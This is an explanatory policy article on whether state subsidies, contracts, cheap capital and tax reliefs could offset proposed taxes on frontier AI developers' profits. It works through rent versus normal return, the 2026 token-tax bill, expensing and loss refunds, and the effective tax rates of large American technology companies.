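# State subsidies and national-security backing as offsets to taxes on AI profits

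## What would it mean for state support to offset a tax on AI profits?

A government offsets a tax on AI profits when it gives back, in another form, part or all of the return that the tax takes away. The taxpayers are frontier developers, the companies and public bodies that train the most capable general AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed several plans to tax such companies. Governments also buy from them, subsidise them, lend to them and in some cases own parts of them, so the effect of a tax depends partly on what the state pays out at the same time.

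### Normal return and rent

Whether a tax slows investment depends on which part of the profit it takes. Suppose investors can earn 10% a year elsewhere at similar risk. They will put $100 million into a data centre only if they expect it to earn at least $10 million a year. That $10 million is the normal return, the minimum investors need in order to invest. If the data centre earns $25 million a year, the other $15 million is what economists call rent, meaning profit above the normal return.

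A 40% tax on all profit takes $10 million of the $25 million. The investors keep $15 million and would still build. But suppose they are also considering a weaker site, which costs $100 million too and is expected to earn $12 million a year. The tax would take $4.8 million of that and leave $7.2 million, which is less than they need, so they would put their money elsewhere. A windfall tax is an extra tax on profits above a set level or above a past average. If one replaced the 40% tax, with the same rate and the level set at $10 million, it would take only $0.8 million from the weaker site and leave $11.2 million, so the investors would build both sites.

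This is the standard case for taxing rent, and Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, make it for AI: a tax on a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact. State support enters at the weaker site. Under the tax on all profit, an extra $2.8 million a year after tax would be enough to revive the project, and $4.8 million would put the investors back where they started. (The example leaves out deductions for the cost of equipment, which can rescue the weaker site by themselves.)

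Frontier AI has some features that tend to produce rents. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces unusually high profits to market power, scarcity and crises, and the first two apply to frontier AI. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can try, while serving one more customer costs little. Advanced chips are scarce, so a developer that has secured a large supply can sell services that others lack the chips to provide. A developer whose model is some months ahead can also charge more until its rivals catch up.

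Some of the rent from frontier AI may go to chip makers and cloud companies, which a tax on developers would not reach. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for example, spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

Risk makes rent hard to recognise even in the right company's accounts. If five developers each raise $100 million, and four never earn anything while the fifth earns $50 million a year, the winner shows a 50% return. Most of that looks like a windfall, but investors who backed all five have earned only 10% a year on their $500 million. The same windfall tax would take $16 million a year from the winner and cut the investors' overall return to 6.8%. If they had foreseen the tax, they might not have backed any of the five. A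 government that taxes the winners of a risky contest without sharing the losers' losses is taxing some of the normal return.

### Four ways to tax AI money

An ordinary corporate income tax takes a share of all profit, meaning revenue minus expenses. A windfall tax is meant to fall on the rent. Under a levy on usage revenue, the developer owes a percentage of what customers pay to use its models, whether or not it made a profit on them. The fourth method is a tax paid in shares, which Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, suggested in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The best-known version is Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time 50% stake in large AI companies. A company without profits can still pay in shares. If investors believe that the government will do this only once, the tax falls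 on existing value and leaves new projects as attractive as before, but if they expect a second round, they will ask for a higher return.

On 6 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax AI usage. The tax is based on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a language model reads or produces and that developers commonly use to set prices. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a large AI company would owe either 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever is greater. These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or lower and increase as unemployment rises. The money would pay for a new federal jobs agency. According to PolicyRisk, a site that follows legislation, the tax would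 begin a year after enactment, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust it in an extraordinary national emergency. An administration that regarded competition with China as such an emergency might try to use that power.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that nobody can say reliably what counts as one token. Casar answered this objection in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, saying that taxing the higher of tokens and revenue stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining the token.

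Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, are harder to tax because their developers may sell nothing. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes a bill that would tax the company that deploys such a model, if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. On that description, a company that ran a downloaded foreign model for any other purpose would not owe the tax.

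The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood would draw the tax base more narrowly. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, they accept token taxes on final users as a form of consumption tax, but would exempt sales between businesses because tax on those sales accumulates at each stage of production. That exemption would probably remove much of the revenue. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), Anthropic counted more than half of the Fortune 500 among customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months.

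Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested the 3% figure a year earlier. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he floated a "token tax" under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution, and said this was plainly against his own economic interest. He has not turned the idea into a detailed proposal. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he discussed taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax as ways to pay for income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, but gave no rate. Anthropic's accompanying framework reserved basic income and shared ownership for a scenario of "unprecedented" unemployment, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*. When Fortune asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September whether they supported the taxes before Congress,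 neither replied.

At the end of 2026 neither levy is law. The House sent Casar's bill to its Committee on Education and Workforce and its Committee on Ways and Means, according to the official record of U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). The bill lapses when this Congress ends in the first days of January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress would be more receptive, because Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who has drafted his own tax on data centres, is to chair the Senate committee that writes tax law. But a Republican president can veto what they pass, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*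 (2026), considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

### Five kinds of support

Governments help AI developers in many ways, most of which come down to one of these:

| Kind of support | What the government does | How this restores a return |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Pays for models, services or research | Adds revenue, less the cost of doing the work |
| Capital | Lends money, or buys shares directly or through a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund owned by a state) | Supplies money on easier terms than private investors would |
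| Tax relief | Exempts a developer, or lets it deduct costs sooner | Cuts the tax bill itself |
| Inputs | Provides compute (the use of advanced chips), land or power free or below market price | Lowers costs |
| Bearing of risk | Guarantees a loan, promises to buy later, or covers losses | Lowers the return that investors demand |

Announcements about state backing for AI tend to report the full amount of the tax relief, contract or loan, but its value to the company depends on the form of support. Tax relief of $1 billion is worth $1 billion to the company that receives it. A $1 billion contract on which the developer earns a 10% margin is worth $100 million before tax, and a $1 billion loan at three percentage points below the market rate saves $30 million a year.

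The kinds of support also differ in how closely they tie a company to the government. Any company that meets the conditions can claim a general tax break, and it owes the government nothing afterwards. But a developer that gets most of its chips or capital from one government is a state-backed developer, meaning one that depends on a government for a large part of its capital, revenue or inputs.

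A developer can also receive state support long before it owes any tax on profits. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while sales tax exemptions, property tax reductions and faster equipment write-offs already help to pay for the AI boom. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, publicly supports Casar's bill, but companies' reported results support his claim about the losses. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026.

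About $72.4 billion of that loss is a non-cash charge, according to Financial Express, chiefly for notes that convert into shares. The recorded cost of what the company had promised the noteholders rose with its valuation. The loss from operations was only $693 million, compared with $8.1 billion in the whole of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion and calls the company profitable. None of these numbers is taxable profit, which is calculated under separate rules, and American law lets a company deduct past losses from later profits, within limits. Anthropic could therefore report a profit for some time before it owed much tax on it, though the delay looks shorter than the headline loss suggests.

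The choice of tax matters a good deal in the meantime. A 3% levy on Anthropic's revenue would have cost it about $490 million in that half-year, while a tax on operating profit would have raised nothing. Early support can also offset a larger tax that comes later, because for investors who need a 10% annual return, a dollar of support today is worth as much as $1.61 of tax due in five years.

### The two claims

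People who doubt that a tax would slow AI development, or who fear what else it would do, can draw on two different claims.

One meaning is that state support cancels the tax's effect, so that development goes on as fast as before. This assumes that the tax would otherwise slow development. A tax that took only economic rent might not, in which case any new support would speed development up. But developers can use current rents to fund future models, so a tax on rents leaves them with less cash for this even if it makes no individual project unprofitable. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, so a shortage looks unlikely, but Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

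Support that was in place before the tax cannot offset it. Investors had already counted on that support when they made their plans, and the tax lowers the return they expected. With such support, the state may well still speed up AI on balance. But to keep the tax from slowing development, the government has to add new support that reaches projects the tax would otherwise have stopped.

The other claim is that a tax on private profits moves AI development towards state-backed developers, and that these race harder. Either step may fail. A race motive is a reason to develop AI faster because a rival might get there first. Governments plainly have one. Axios cites worry about losing ground to China as one reason Washington said so little about AI and jobs. Private companies have one too. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless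 it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. So the claim holds only if state-backed developers would race harder than the private companies they displace.

Either claim can be true without the other. If Washington responded to a tax by buying more from every American developer, in proportion to what each lost to the tax, development would continue at the same pace and no developer would gain on another. The first claim would then be true and the second false. If Washington offered no support, American companies would cut their weaker projects and total development might slow, while a developer in the Gulf or China whose government did not require a normal return would continue and take a larger share. If that developer also raced harder, the second claim would be true without the first.

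Both claims can be true at once if support is selective, for instance if the government makes up the lost return only for developers that accept its capital or work mainly on its contracts. Spreading support more evenly strengthens the first claim but gives less reason to expect the shift that the second depends on.

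## How much support would cancel a given tax?

Fully compensating a developer's owners for a tax can cost the government three times as much as keeping the developer's next project profitable enough to build. Under some taxes, the next project needs no support. A simple set of accounts makes both amounts easier to follow.

### The reference case

The reference case is an invented developer with annual revenue of $60 billion, annual profit of $15 billion, and $60 billion of capital, all from shareholders. If investors need a return of 10% a year, $6 billion of the profit is the normal return and the other $9 billion is rent. For scale, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 ran at a little over half the developer's annual rate.

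A one-third tax on the rent, a 20% tax on all profit, or a 5% levy on revenue would each raise $3 billion a year from this developer. The average effective tax rate, meaning tax paid in a year divided by pre-tax profit, would be 20% in each case.

That average is a poor guide to whether the developer will build anything more. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) warns that such an average can mislead because it mixes the tax on past investments with the tax on current ones. The marginal effective tax rate is the share of the return that tax takes from an additional investment only just worth making. It differs widely between these three taxes, even though the yearly bill is the same.

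### Replacing $3 billion a year

Support must first replace the money the tax takes. If the government does not tax the grant, $3 billion a year is enough.

Contracts have to be much larger. Under a cost-plus contract, which Washington used widely in the Second World War, the buyer repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee. If the fee is 10% of costs, the developer must do $30 billion of work a year to earn $3 billion in fees. The government then pays $33 billion a year, more than half of the developer's revenue from its existing customers.

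The government can make capital cheaper by accepting a lower return on it. If it provided the whole $60 billion and asked for 5% a year instead of 10%, the developer would save $3 billion a year. If it provided only half, it would have to ask for no return at all to save the developer the same amount.

But support usually counts as income. The 20% profit tax would take $600 million of a $3 billion grant, so the grant would have to rise to $3.75 billion, and the contract's costs to $37.5 billion. Cheaper share capital does not change the developer's taxable profit, so the reduction needed in its cost stays at five percentage points. Cheaper loans would raise taxable profit, because the developer would have less interest to deduct. A one-third rent tax takes more of the support. It would take a third of a grant, because a grant ties up no capital and is therefore all rent.

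| Support needed each year | Support untaxed | Support taxed at 20% | Support taxed at one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $3 billion | $3.75 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Contract costs, at a 10% fee | $30 billion | $37.5 billion | $45 billion |
| Cut in the return on $60 billion of share capital | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |

The same sums work for any developer. Write T for the yearly tax bill, t for the tax rate on the support, f for the fee as a share of contract costs, and K for the share capital that the government supplies. Then:

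- grant = T ÷ (1 − t)
- contract costs = T ÷ (f × (1 − t))
- cut in the return on capital = T ÷ K

The contract formula counts only the fee as a gain, because it assumes that the developer would not otherwise have done the work. If the government instead pays for a training run that the developer had already planned for its commercial models, the whole payment is a gain. Adding the share of contract costs already planned to f accounts for this. If that share were one-tenth, replacing the $3 billion would take $15 billion of untaxed contract work instead of $30 billion. If all the costs were already planned, about $2.7 billion would be enough. An outsider who knows the size of a contract but not what the developer would have done without it can therefore easily misjudge its value to the developer by a factor of ten.

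Contracts are also worth less when the work requires chips the developer doesn't have to spare. If $30 billion of government work requires $10 billion of extra chips, the shareholders who pay for them need a return of $1 billion a year, which leaves only $2 billion of the fee. The developer does worse if it cannot get the extra chips and has to take capacity from ordinary customers. The reference developer spends $45 billion to earn its $15 billion, so each dollar of cost brings in 33 cents of profit from ordinary customers but only 10 cents from the government. Moving $30 billion of work from customers to the government would add $3 billion in fees but give up $10 billion in profit. A developer in that position would want a higher fee or some other reason to take the contract.

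### What the tax does to the next project

The support needed to replace the money a developer loses to a tax can differ from the support needed to keep its next project worth funding. For example, a project might cost $100 now and bring in $110 a year later, when the equipment is worthless. That 10% return is just enough for investors to go ahead.

Ordinary tax rules let the developer deduct the cost of equipment as it wears out, in this example at the end of the year. Taxable profit is $10, and a 20% tax takes $2, leaving the investors an 8% return. They can earn more elsewhere, so the project doesn't go ahead.

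Expensing restores the project's pre-tax return. It means deducting the full cost of an investment in the year the developer makes it, which American law allows for equipment as 100% bonus depreciation. The developer spends $100, deducts it at once from the profits of its existing business, and saves $20 in tax, so it has put in only $80 of its own money. A year later it receives $110, has nothing left to deduct, pays $22 in tax and keeps $88. That is a 10% return on $80, the same as before tax. Bakija (2011), in *How taxes affect incentives to invest*, works through the same project at a 30% tax rate, where the return is 7% without expensing and 10% with it. Deducting half the cost at once and half later restores only part of the lost return, leaving investors with about 8.9% at a 20% tax rate.

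A pure rent tax takes nothing from a project that earns only the normal return, but the government has to decide what counts as normal. One method, the allowance for corporate equity, lets a company deduct a set return on its shareholders' capital along with its other costs. If the government set that return at 5% when investors needed 10%, a one-third tax would take $1.67 from a project earning 10% on $100 of shareholders' capital, leaving a return of 8.3%.

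A levy on revenue reduces the return the most. At 5% it takes $5.50 of the $110, however much the project cost, and leaves a return of 4.5%. Expensing cannot offset the levy, because a revenue levy has no deductions.

| Tax | Yearly bill in the reference case | What a 10% project keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of profit, without expensing | $3 billion | 8% |
| 20% of profit, with expensing | $3 billion or less | 10% |
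| One-third of rent | $3 billion | 10% |
| 5% of revenue | $3 billion | 4.5% |

A profit tax with expensing may collect little from frontier developers for as long as they keep growing fast, because they can deduct the full cost of new capacity in the year they add it. A developer that only replaces worn-out equipment owes the same tax each year with or without expensing. But if the reference developer also adds $5 billion of new capacity in a year, it owes $2 billion, or nothing if it adds $15 billion.

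Borrowing can turn the tax into a subsidy. If the developer borrows the $100 at 10% and deducts both the interest and the full cost, the return by Bakija's method rises to 12.5%, which is more than the project would earn with no tax.

Chips that lose a fifth of their cost each year have to earn about $30 in their first year for every $100 spent on them, $20 to cover that loss and $10 for the investors. A 20% profit tax without expensing raises that to $32.50, an increase of about 8%. The Congressional Research Service uses estimates in which investment falls by 0.3% to 0.9% for each 1% rise in the amount an investment must earn. On those estimates, the tax would cut the developer's investment by 2.5% to 7.5% in the long run, well below the 20% tax rate. The estimates come from ordinary business investment, and a newer one, which the Service distrusts, is much higher.

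### When the result holds

The economist E. Cary Brown explained in 1948 why expensing has this effect. In his account, as retold in Morrow's *Government as Investor* (2017), a government that allows expensing "would literally be a partner" in the investment. With a 20% tax, it puts up $20 of the $100 and later takes $22 of the $110. On a project that earns 25%, its $20 becomes $25 and the investors' $80 becomes $100. Since $20 would have grown to $22 at the normal return, the government gains $3, a fifth of the $15 of rent, without changing what investors choose to build.

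According to *Cash-Flow Business Taxation Revisited* (Boadway, Sato and Tremblay, 2015), this requires the government to share losses in full and the tax rate to stay constant. Both conditions could easily fail for frontier AI.

The project above got its $20 because the developer had other profits to deduct the cost from. A start-up with no profits can only carry its $100 loss forward. A year later it deducts the loss from the $110 it receives, pays 20% tax on the remaining $10, and keeps an 8% return, so expensing has not helped it. If the government added 10% interest to the unused loss, the start-up could deduct $110, owe no tax and keep the full 10%. Economists have shown that carrying losses forward with interest can work as well as an immediate refund, but only if the company is certain to get the money eventually. A company that goes bankrupt would need a cash refund.

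Morrow quotes Brown's view that writing off equipment in one year, with a reasonably long period for carrying losses forward, would probably come "very close" to the ideal. That seems right for an established company with one bad year, but not for a developer that loses money for a decade or closes.

A government can go further, as Norway does with oil and gas. Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system* describes a special tax of 71.8%, which brings the combined marginal rate to 78%. Since 2022 companies have deducted investments immediately when calculating the special tax, and the state reimburses that tax's share of their losses. A very high tax rate can therefore go together with a low marginal burden if the state is willing to pay companies that are losing money. Congress seems unlikely to do that for AI developers.

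A rate increase can do even more harm than an unrefunded loss. Suppose the developer deducts its $100 investment immediately at a 20% tax rate, and the rate has doubled to 40% by the time the project returns $110. The developer has put in $80 after tax, owes $44, and keeps $66, so a project that should have earned 10% loses 17.5%. The rates in Casar's bill rise with unemployment, and a profit tax built the same way would expose investors to this risk just when AI was having its largest effects. Bradford (1997), in *Transition to and Tax Rate Flexibility in a Cash-Flow Type Tax*, considers protecting investors by letting old investments keep their old rate or by replacing the immediate deduction with gradual deductions plus interest.

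### If rent is the prize

The main objection to taxing rents is that developers do risky research to earn them. Economic models of AI can omit this incentive. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that a tax on an AI monopolist's profit falls on pure rents and does not distort pre-tax incomes. But AI in their model becomes more productive without anyone risking money on research, and they leave open whether monopoly's advantages in spurring AI development outweigh its costs. Their result therefore concerns how to share the gains from existing AI and cannot settle whether a tax would slow the development of the next AI model.

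The support needed to cancel a tax depends on whether the tax refunds losses. Suppose five start-ups each spend $100 on research. Four get nothing, and the fifth receives $550 a year later. Together they have turned $500 into $550, a return of 10%. Under a 20% tax with expensing and full refunds, each start-up gets $20 back at once, so investors have put in only $400. The winner pays $110 in tax and keeps $440, so the return on the $400 is still 10%.

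Without refunds, investors put in the full $500. The winner deducts its own $100, pays 20% of the other $450, and keeps $460. The same tax rate turns a gain of 10% into a loss of 8%. Letting the winner carry its loss forward with interest would hardly help, because most of the reduction in return comes from the four losers, which never have a profit to deduct from.

Payoffs from real start-ups are at least as lopsided. Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025) studied American venture capital deals and found that 84% of founders get nothing when they sell or close their company, while the top 2% get 80% of the total value. They also modelled a tax on gains as they build up, with refunds that act as a kind of insurance when those gains disappear. Founders would own 25% less of their companies at the end on average, but the share who receive anything would rise from 16% to 47%.

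A tax may even encourage risk-taking if the government shares losses as fully as gains. Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave argued in 1944, as Morrow recounts, that such a tax lowers an investor's risk as much as the return, so the investor can bet more. If the government shares only the gains, the investor bets less. Boadway and colleagues caution that when owners dislike risk, part of what they earn is payment for bearing it, and even a tax that fully refunds losses takes a share of that payment.

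The evidence on how people respond is less clear than the arithmetic, and it comes from groups that don't much resemble OpenAI. *"Success Taxes," Entrepreneurial Entry, and Innovation* (Gentry and Hubbard, 2005) found that taxing success more heavily discourages people at every level of education from starting to work for themselves. Its results for innovative entrepreneurs were mixed, and those who moved into innovative industries seemed unaffected. *Implications of Tax Loss Asymmetry for Owners of S Corporations* (Goodman, Patel and Saunders-Scott, 2023) studied American companies whose owners pay the tax on the profits themselves, and found that unequal treatment of losses discourages risky investment.

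The objection is also weaker when the potential payoff is very large. If the winning start-up received $1,000 instead of $550, investors would double their money before tax and still gain 64% after a 20% tax with no refunds for losses, so they would surely invest again. The tax stops investments that would be barely profitable without it, and nobody knows how many of those there are in frontier AI.

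A tax on AI profits that gave no refunds for losses would favour large, diversified companies over new ones, even if total research hardly fell. Google can deduct a failed AI project's losses from its advertising profits, which works like a refund, but a start-up that does only AI has no other profits to deduct them from.

### Lump sums and new capacity

Suppose the government takes $3 billion through the 20% profit tax, without expensing, and returns it as a grant that the developer receives whatever it does. The owners are as well off as before. But the next project still earns only 8% after tax, and investors can earn 10% elsewhere, so it makes sense for the developer to turn the project down and pay out the grant to its shareholders. The tax has therefore slowed development even though the government has returned all the money.

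The exception is a developer that is short of cash and cannot borrow, perhaps because lenders cannot tell whether its projects are good. A grant might then pay for something the developer already wanted to build.

Otherwise, only money that the developer gets if it builds counts, and much less than $3 billion of it is needed. The profit tax takes $1.2 billion from the normal return, which discourages investment in equipment, and $1.8 billion from rent, which does not. Suppose the developer's capital is all chips that lose a fifth of their cost each year. To keep $60 billion of capital, it buys $20 billion of new chips a year, alongside older ones worth $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion. If $100 of chips earns exactly the normal return, the tax on it totals $6 over five years, worth about $4.84 on the day of purchase. An untaxed subsidy of just under 5% on new chips would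 cancel that, at a cost of slightly less than $1 billion a year.

The government could even speed up development while taxing the developer more. Suppose it doubles the profit tax to 40%, which raises $6 billion, and spends half of that on a 15% subsidy for new chips. The developer is $3 billion a year worse off than it would be with neither the tax nor the subsidy. But $100 of chips now costs it $85, and the tax on their normal return is worth about $9.67. A $100 purchase that would only just have broken even with no tax now leaves the developer more than $5 ahead, so it will buy more chips than it would have with neither policy.

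Government contracts and low-interest loans also vary in whether they affect investment. A government fee for access to an existing model is close to a lump sum, but a commitment to buy computing time from an unbuilt data centre can determine whether the developer builds it. A low-interest loan for new equipment changes the owners' investment decisions, while one that refinances old equipment only makes them richer.

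According to the government's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*, a 25% levy in 2022 raised Britain's tax on oil and gas profits from 40% to 65%, but a new allowance meant companies saved 91p in tax for every £1 they invested. *OT21725*, a page of HMRC's tax manual, shows that the allowance was 80% of spending from 26 May to the end of that year, and later 29%.

The relief was generous enough to make bad projects profitable. TaxWatch's *Investment allowances* points out that companies would get relief at 91% while building and pay tax at only 40% on the profits, which would arrive after the levy had ended. At those rates, a company could spend £100 on a project that brought back only £20. The project would cost it £9 after relief and return £12 after tax, so the company would gain £3 from a project that lost £80 before tax. A government that subsidised AI data centres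 on such terms would get more of them, including some that nobody needed.

Tax Policy Associates (2022) instead expected companies to move investment already planned for 2026 into 2025 to claim the relief, and to relabel other spending so that it qualified. If a government wants more investment in total, money spent on this is mostly wasted. But if the worry is the pace of AI, a data centre that opens two years early does speed things up, even if the developer would have built it anyway.

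Norway tried something similar in 2020, when the pandemic and a slump in oil prices threatened investment. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which polices state aid there, describes temporary rules that let companies deduct their investments at once, plus an extra 24%, and paid them cash for the tax value of their losses. PE Media Network's *Projects progress on Norwegian tax postponements* reports that the changes revived one project only weeks after its owners postponed it. They had not abandoned it, so the relief may have changed when they invested more than how much.

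## How much tax do American AI firms pay now?

Four of the largest American technology companies owed about 5% of their US profits in federal income tax for 2025, when the statutory rate was 21%. More than half of the gap is tax they have postponed. OpenAI and Anthropic were making losses and owed no federal income tax. If Congress added a new tax on AI profits and used the existing definition of taxable profit, companies could claim the existing deductions against the new tax too.

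### From 21% to 4.9%

The 5% figure comes from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a Washington research group that argues for higher corporate taxes. *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (Gardner, 2026) uses the annual reports of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Tesla. Together the four companies reported $315 billion of US profit and federal tax equal to 4.9% of it. ITEP divides each company's current federal tax, which is the company's own estimate of its bill for the year, by the US pre-tax profit it reports to shareholders.

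The result is an average effective tax rate for whole companies and does not separate out AI. Much of their profit came from advertising, cloud computing and online shopping. Gardner picked the four because their chief executives attended President Trump's 2025 inauguration, so the group includes Tesla, a carmaker, but leaves out Microsoft.

Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, divide the gap by type of relief:

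| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Tax at 21% of $315 billion | 66.2 |
| Faster deductions for equipment | −15.3 |
| Immediate deduction of research costs | −13.8 |
| Share-based pay | −9.7 |
| Research credit | −8.8 |
| Lower rate on foreign income from patents and similar assets | −4.5 |
| Losses from earlier years | −0.2 |
| Other items, which raised the tax | about +1.5 |
| Federal tax for 2025 | 15.4 |

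Congress had been phasing out the immediate deduction for equipment. Companies could deduct only 40% of the cost at once in 2025, and by 2027 they would have had to spread all of it over several years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, permanently restored the full immediate deduction, according to the Congressional Research Service. A profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips in December can now cut that year's tax bill by $2.1 billion.

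The act did the same for domestic research, whose costs companies had been required to spread over five years since 2022. It also let large companies deduct any research costs from those years that they had not yet deducted. *Warren Publishes New Joint Tax Committee Analysis* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, reports that Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected retroactive relief of this kind to save corporations $67 billion in 2026. The money may help pay for new models, but it cannot have encouraged research that the companies had already done.

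The research credit directly reduces a company's tax bill, whereas a deduction reduces its taxable profit. *Meta's Federal Tax Rate Hits an All-Time Low* (Gardner, 2026) puts Meta's research credit at $3.9 billion in 2025, about a sixth of what the credit costs nationwide.

Share-based pay saves tax when a company's shares rise. If Meta grants an engineer shares worth $100,000, and their value rises to $300,000 by the time she receives them, Meta reports a cost of $100,000 to its shareholders but deducts $300,000 from its taxable profit. The extra $200,000 deduction saves it $42,000 in tax. The engineer owes income tax on the full $300,000, so the Treasury may collect more from her than it loses from Meta.

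Interest is missing from the table because a company subtracts it from both its taxable profit and the profit it reports to shareholders. But the 2025 act did raise the limit on the deduction. A company can deduct interest up to 30% of its earnings, and it may now measure those earnings before subtracting depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out. If it earns $20 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, and its depreciation is $15 billion, it can deduct up to $6 billion of interest, compared with $1.5 billion under the old rule. The change helps companies that borrow to buy chips.

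ITEP's later figures include Microsoft. The rates and reliefs below come from its running tally, *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, and the total savings come from its *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026).

| Company | Federal tax rate, 2025 | Saved compared with 21% | Largest relief listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 7.86% | $18.4 billion | Foreign income from patents and similar assets, $3.9 billion |
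| Meta | 3.55% | $13.7 billion | Research costs, $12.6 billion |
| Microsoft | 2.44% | $18.7 billion | Equipment, $12 billion |
| Amazon | 1.37% | $17.4 billion | Equipment, $6.5 billion |

Together with Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase, these companies saved $83 billion. In October 2026 ITEP extended its analysis to 706 large companies and found that they paid an average tax rate of 10.4% on $1.88 trillion of US profit. That was the lowest rate ITEP had found in four decades of such studies. The companies building the most AI data centres therefore paid a rate well below the average for large companies.

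ITEP's totals are more reliable than its breakdown by type of tax break. In March, Wamhoff and Gardner put the research deductions of all four companies at $13.8 billion, but the later tally lists $16.6 billion for Meta and Amazon alone. Companies disclose these details in different ways.

### How much is only postponed?

A company that deducts the full cost of its chips this year has nothing left to deduct for them next year, so its later tax bills are higher. The National Taxpayers Union's *Corporate Investment Is Undermined by Tax Rules* makes this its main reply to ITEP. The Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, points out that Amazon reported an effective tax rate of 19.6% for 2025 under accounting rules, which count postponed tax as a current cost. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout*, Amazon also said the faster deductions do not change what it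 ultimately pays.

Tax deferral explains only part of the gap between the four companies' 4.9% rate and the 21% statutory rate. Faster deductions for equipment and research saved them $29.1 billion. If they eventually pay all of that, their rate rises to about 14%. Most of the remaining seven points are permanent savings from share-based pay, the research credit and the lower rate on foreign income. Amazon's 19.6% accounting rate is higher partly because it also includes state and foreign taxes.

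Companies also gain by postponing tax. For investors who require a 10% annual return, deducting $100 of chips at once instead of evenly over five years is worth about $5, even if the company later pays all the tax it owes. Wamhoff and Gardner add that a company that keeps investing can postpone the tax indefinitely, because each year's new deductions replace those it has used up. The Treasury's loss is already visible in annual corporate tax revenue, which fell by $65 billion after the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Walmart Win Chunk of $65 Billion Trump Tax Cut Windfall* (2026).

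### Meta's 87% tax rate

Meta's federal tax for 2025 was $2.8 billion on $79 billion of US profit. It reported an effective tax rate of 87% for the third quarter, but that is an accounting rate, which includes changes in the tax Meta expects to pay or save in future years.

The cause was the corporate alternative minimum tax, which Congress created in 2022 to make companies with average annual profits above $1 billion pay at least 15% of the profit they report to shareholders. But the law lets them keep the faster deductions for equipment, which is how several can still pay less than 5%. It did not protect research deductions in the same way.

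Meta had a large stock of deductions to use in later years and counted their value as an asset. After the 2025 act lowered its ordinary tax, Meta expected to owe the 15% minimum instead, so it might never benefit from those deductions. It therefore wrote off $15.93 billion of their value in a single quarter, without paying any cash. Meta (2025) calculated that its tax rate would have been 73 percentage points lower without the charge, which would put the rate at about 14%.

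Meta (2026) reversed half of the charge after the Treasury softened the minimum tax's treatment of past research costs in early 2026. The resulting gain of $8.03 billion gave it a tax rate of −23% for the first quarter. Its cash income tax payments changed much less, rising from $448 million in the first quarter of 2025, when its reported rate was 9%, to $541 million in the first quarter of 2026.

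Wamhoff and Gardner believe that the Treasury's new rules for the minimum tax violate the law. The Treasury made the change without a vote in Congress, and an administration that disliked a new tax on AI profits could try to narrow it in the same way. The minimum tax has also raised little so far. The National Taxpayers Union cites payments of just over $500 million, compared with an official estimate of about $35 billion.

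### The tax on the next investment

The Congressional Research Service estimates marginal effective tax rates for a typical corporation, which borrows about a third of what it invests. Under the 2025 act, the rate fell from 10.8% to 3.3% on new equipment and from −28.5% to −47.2% on research.

A negative rate means the tax system adds to the return on an investment. If investors need 10% after tax, equipment has to earn about 10.3% before tax, but research has to earn only 6.8%. Expensing alone removes the company's tax on a project that only just breaks even. The research credit then pays for some of the work, and the interest deduction lowers the cost of borrowing.

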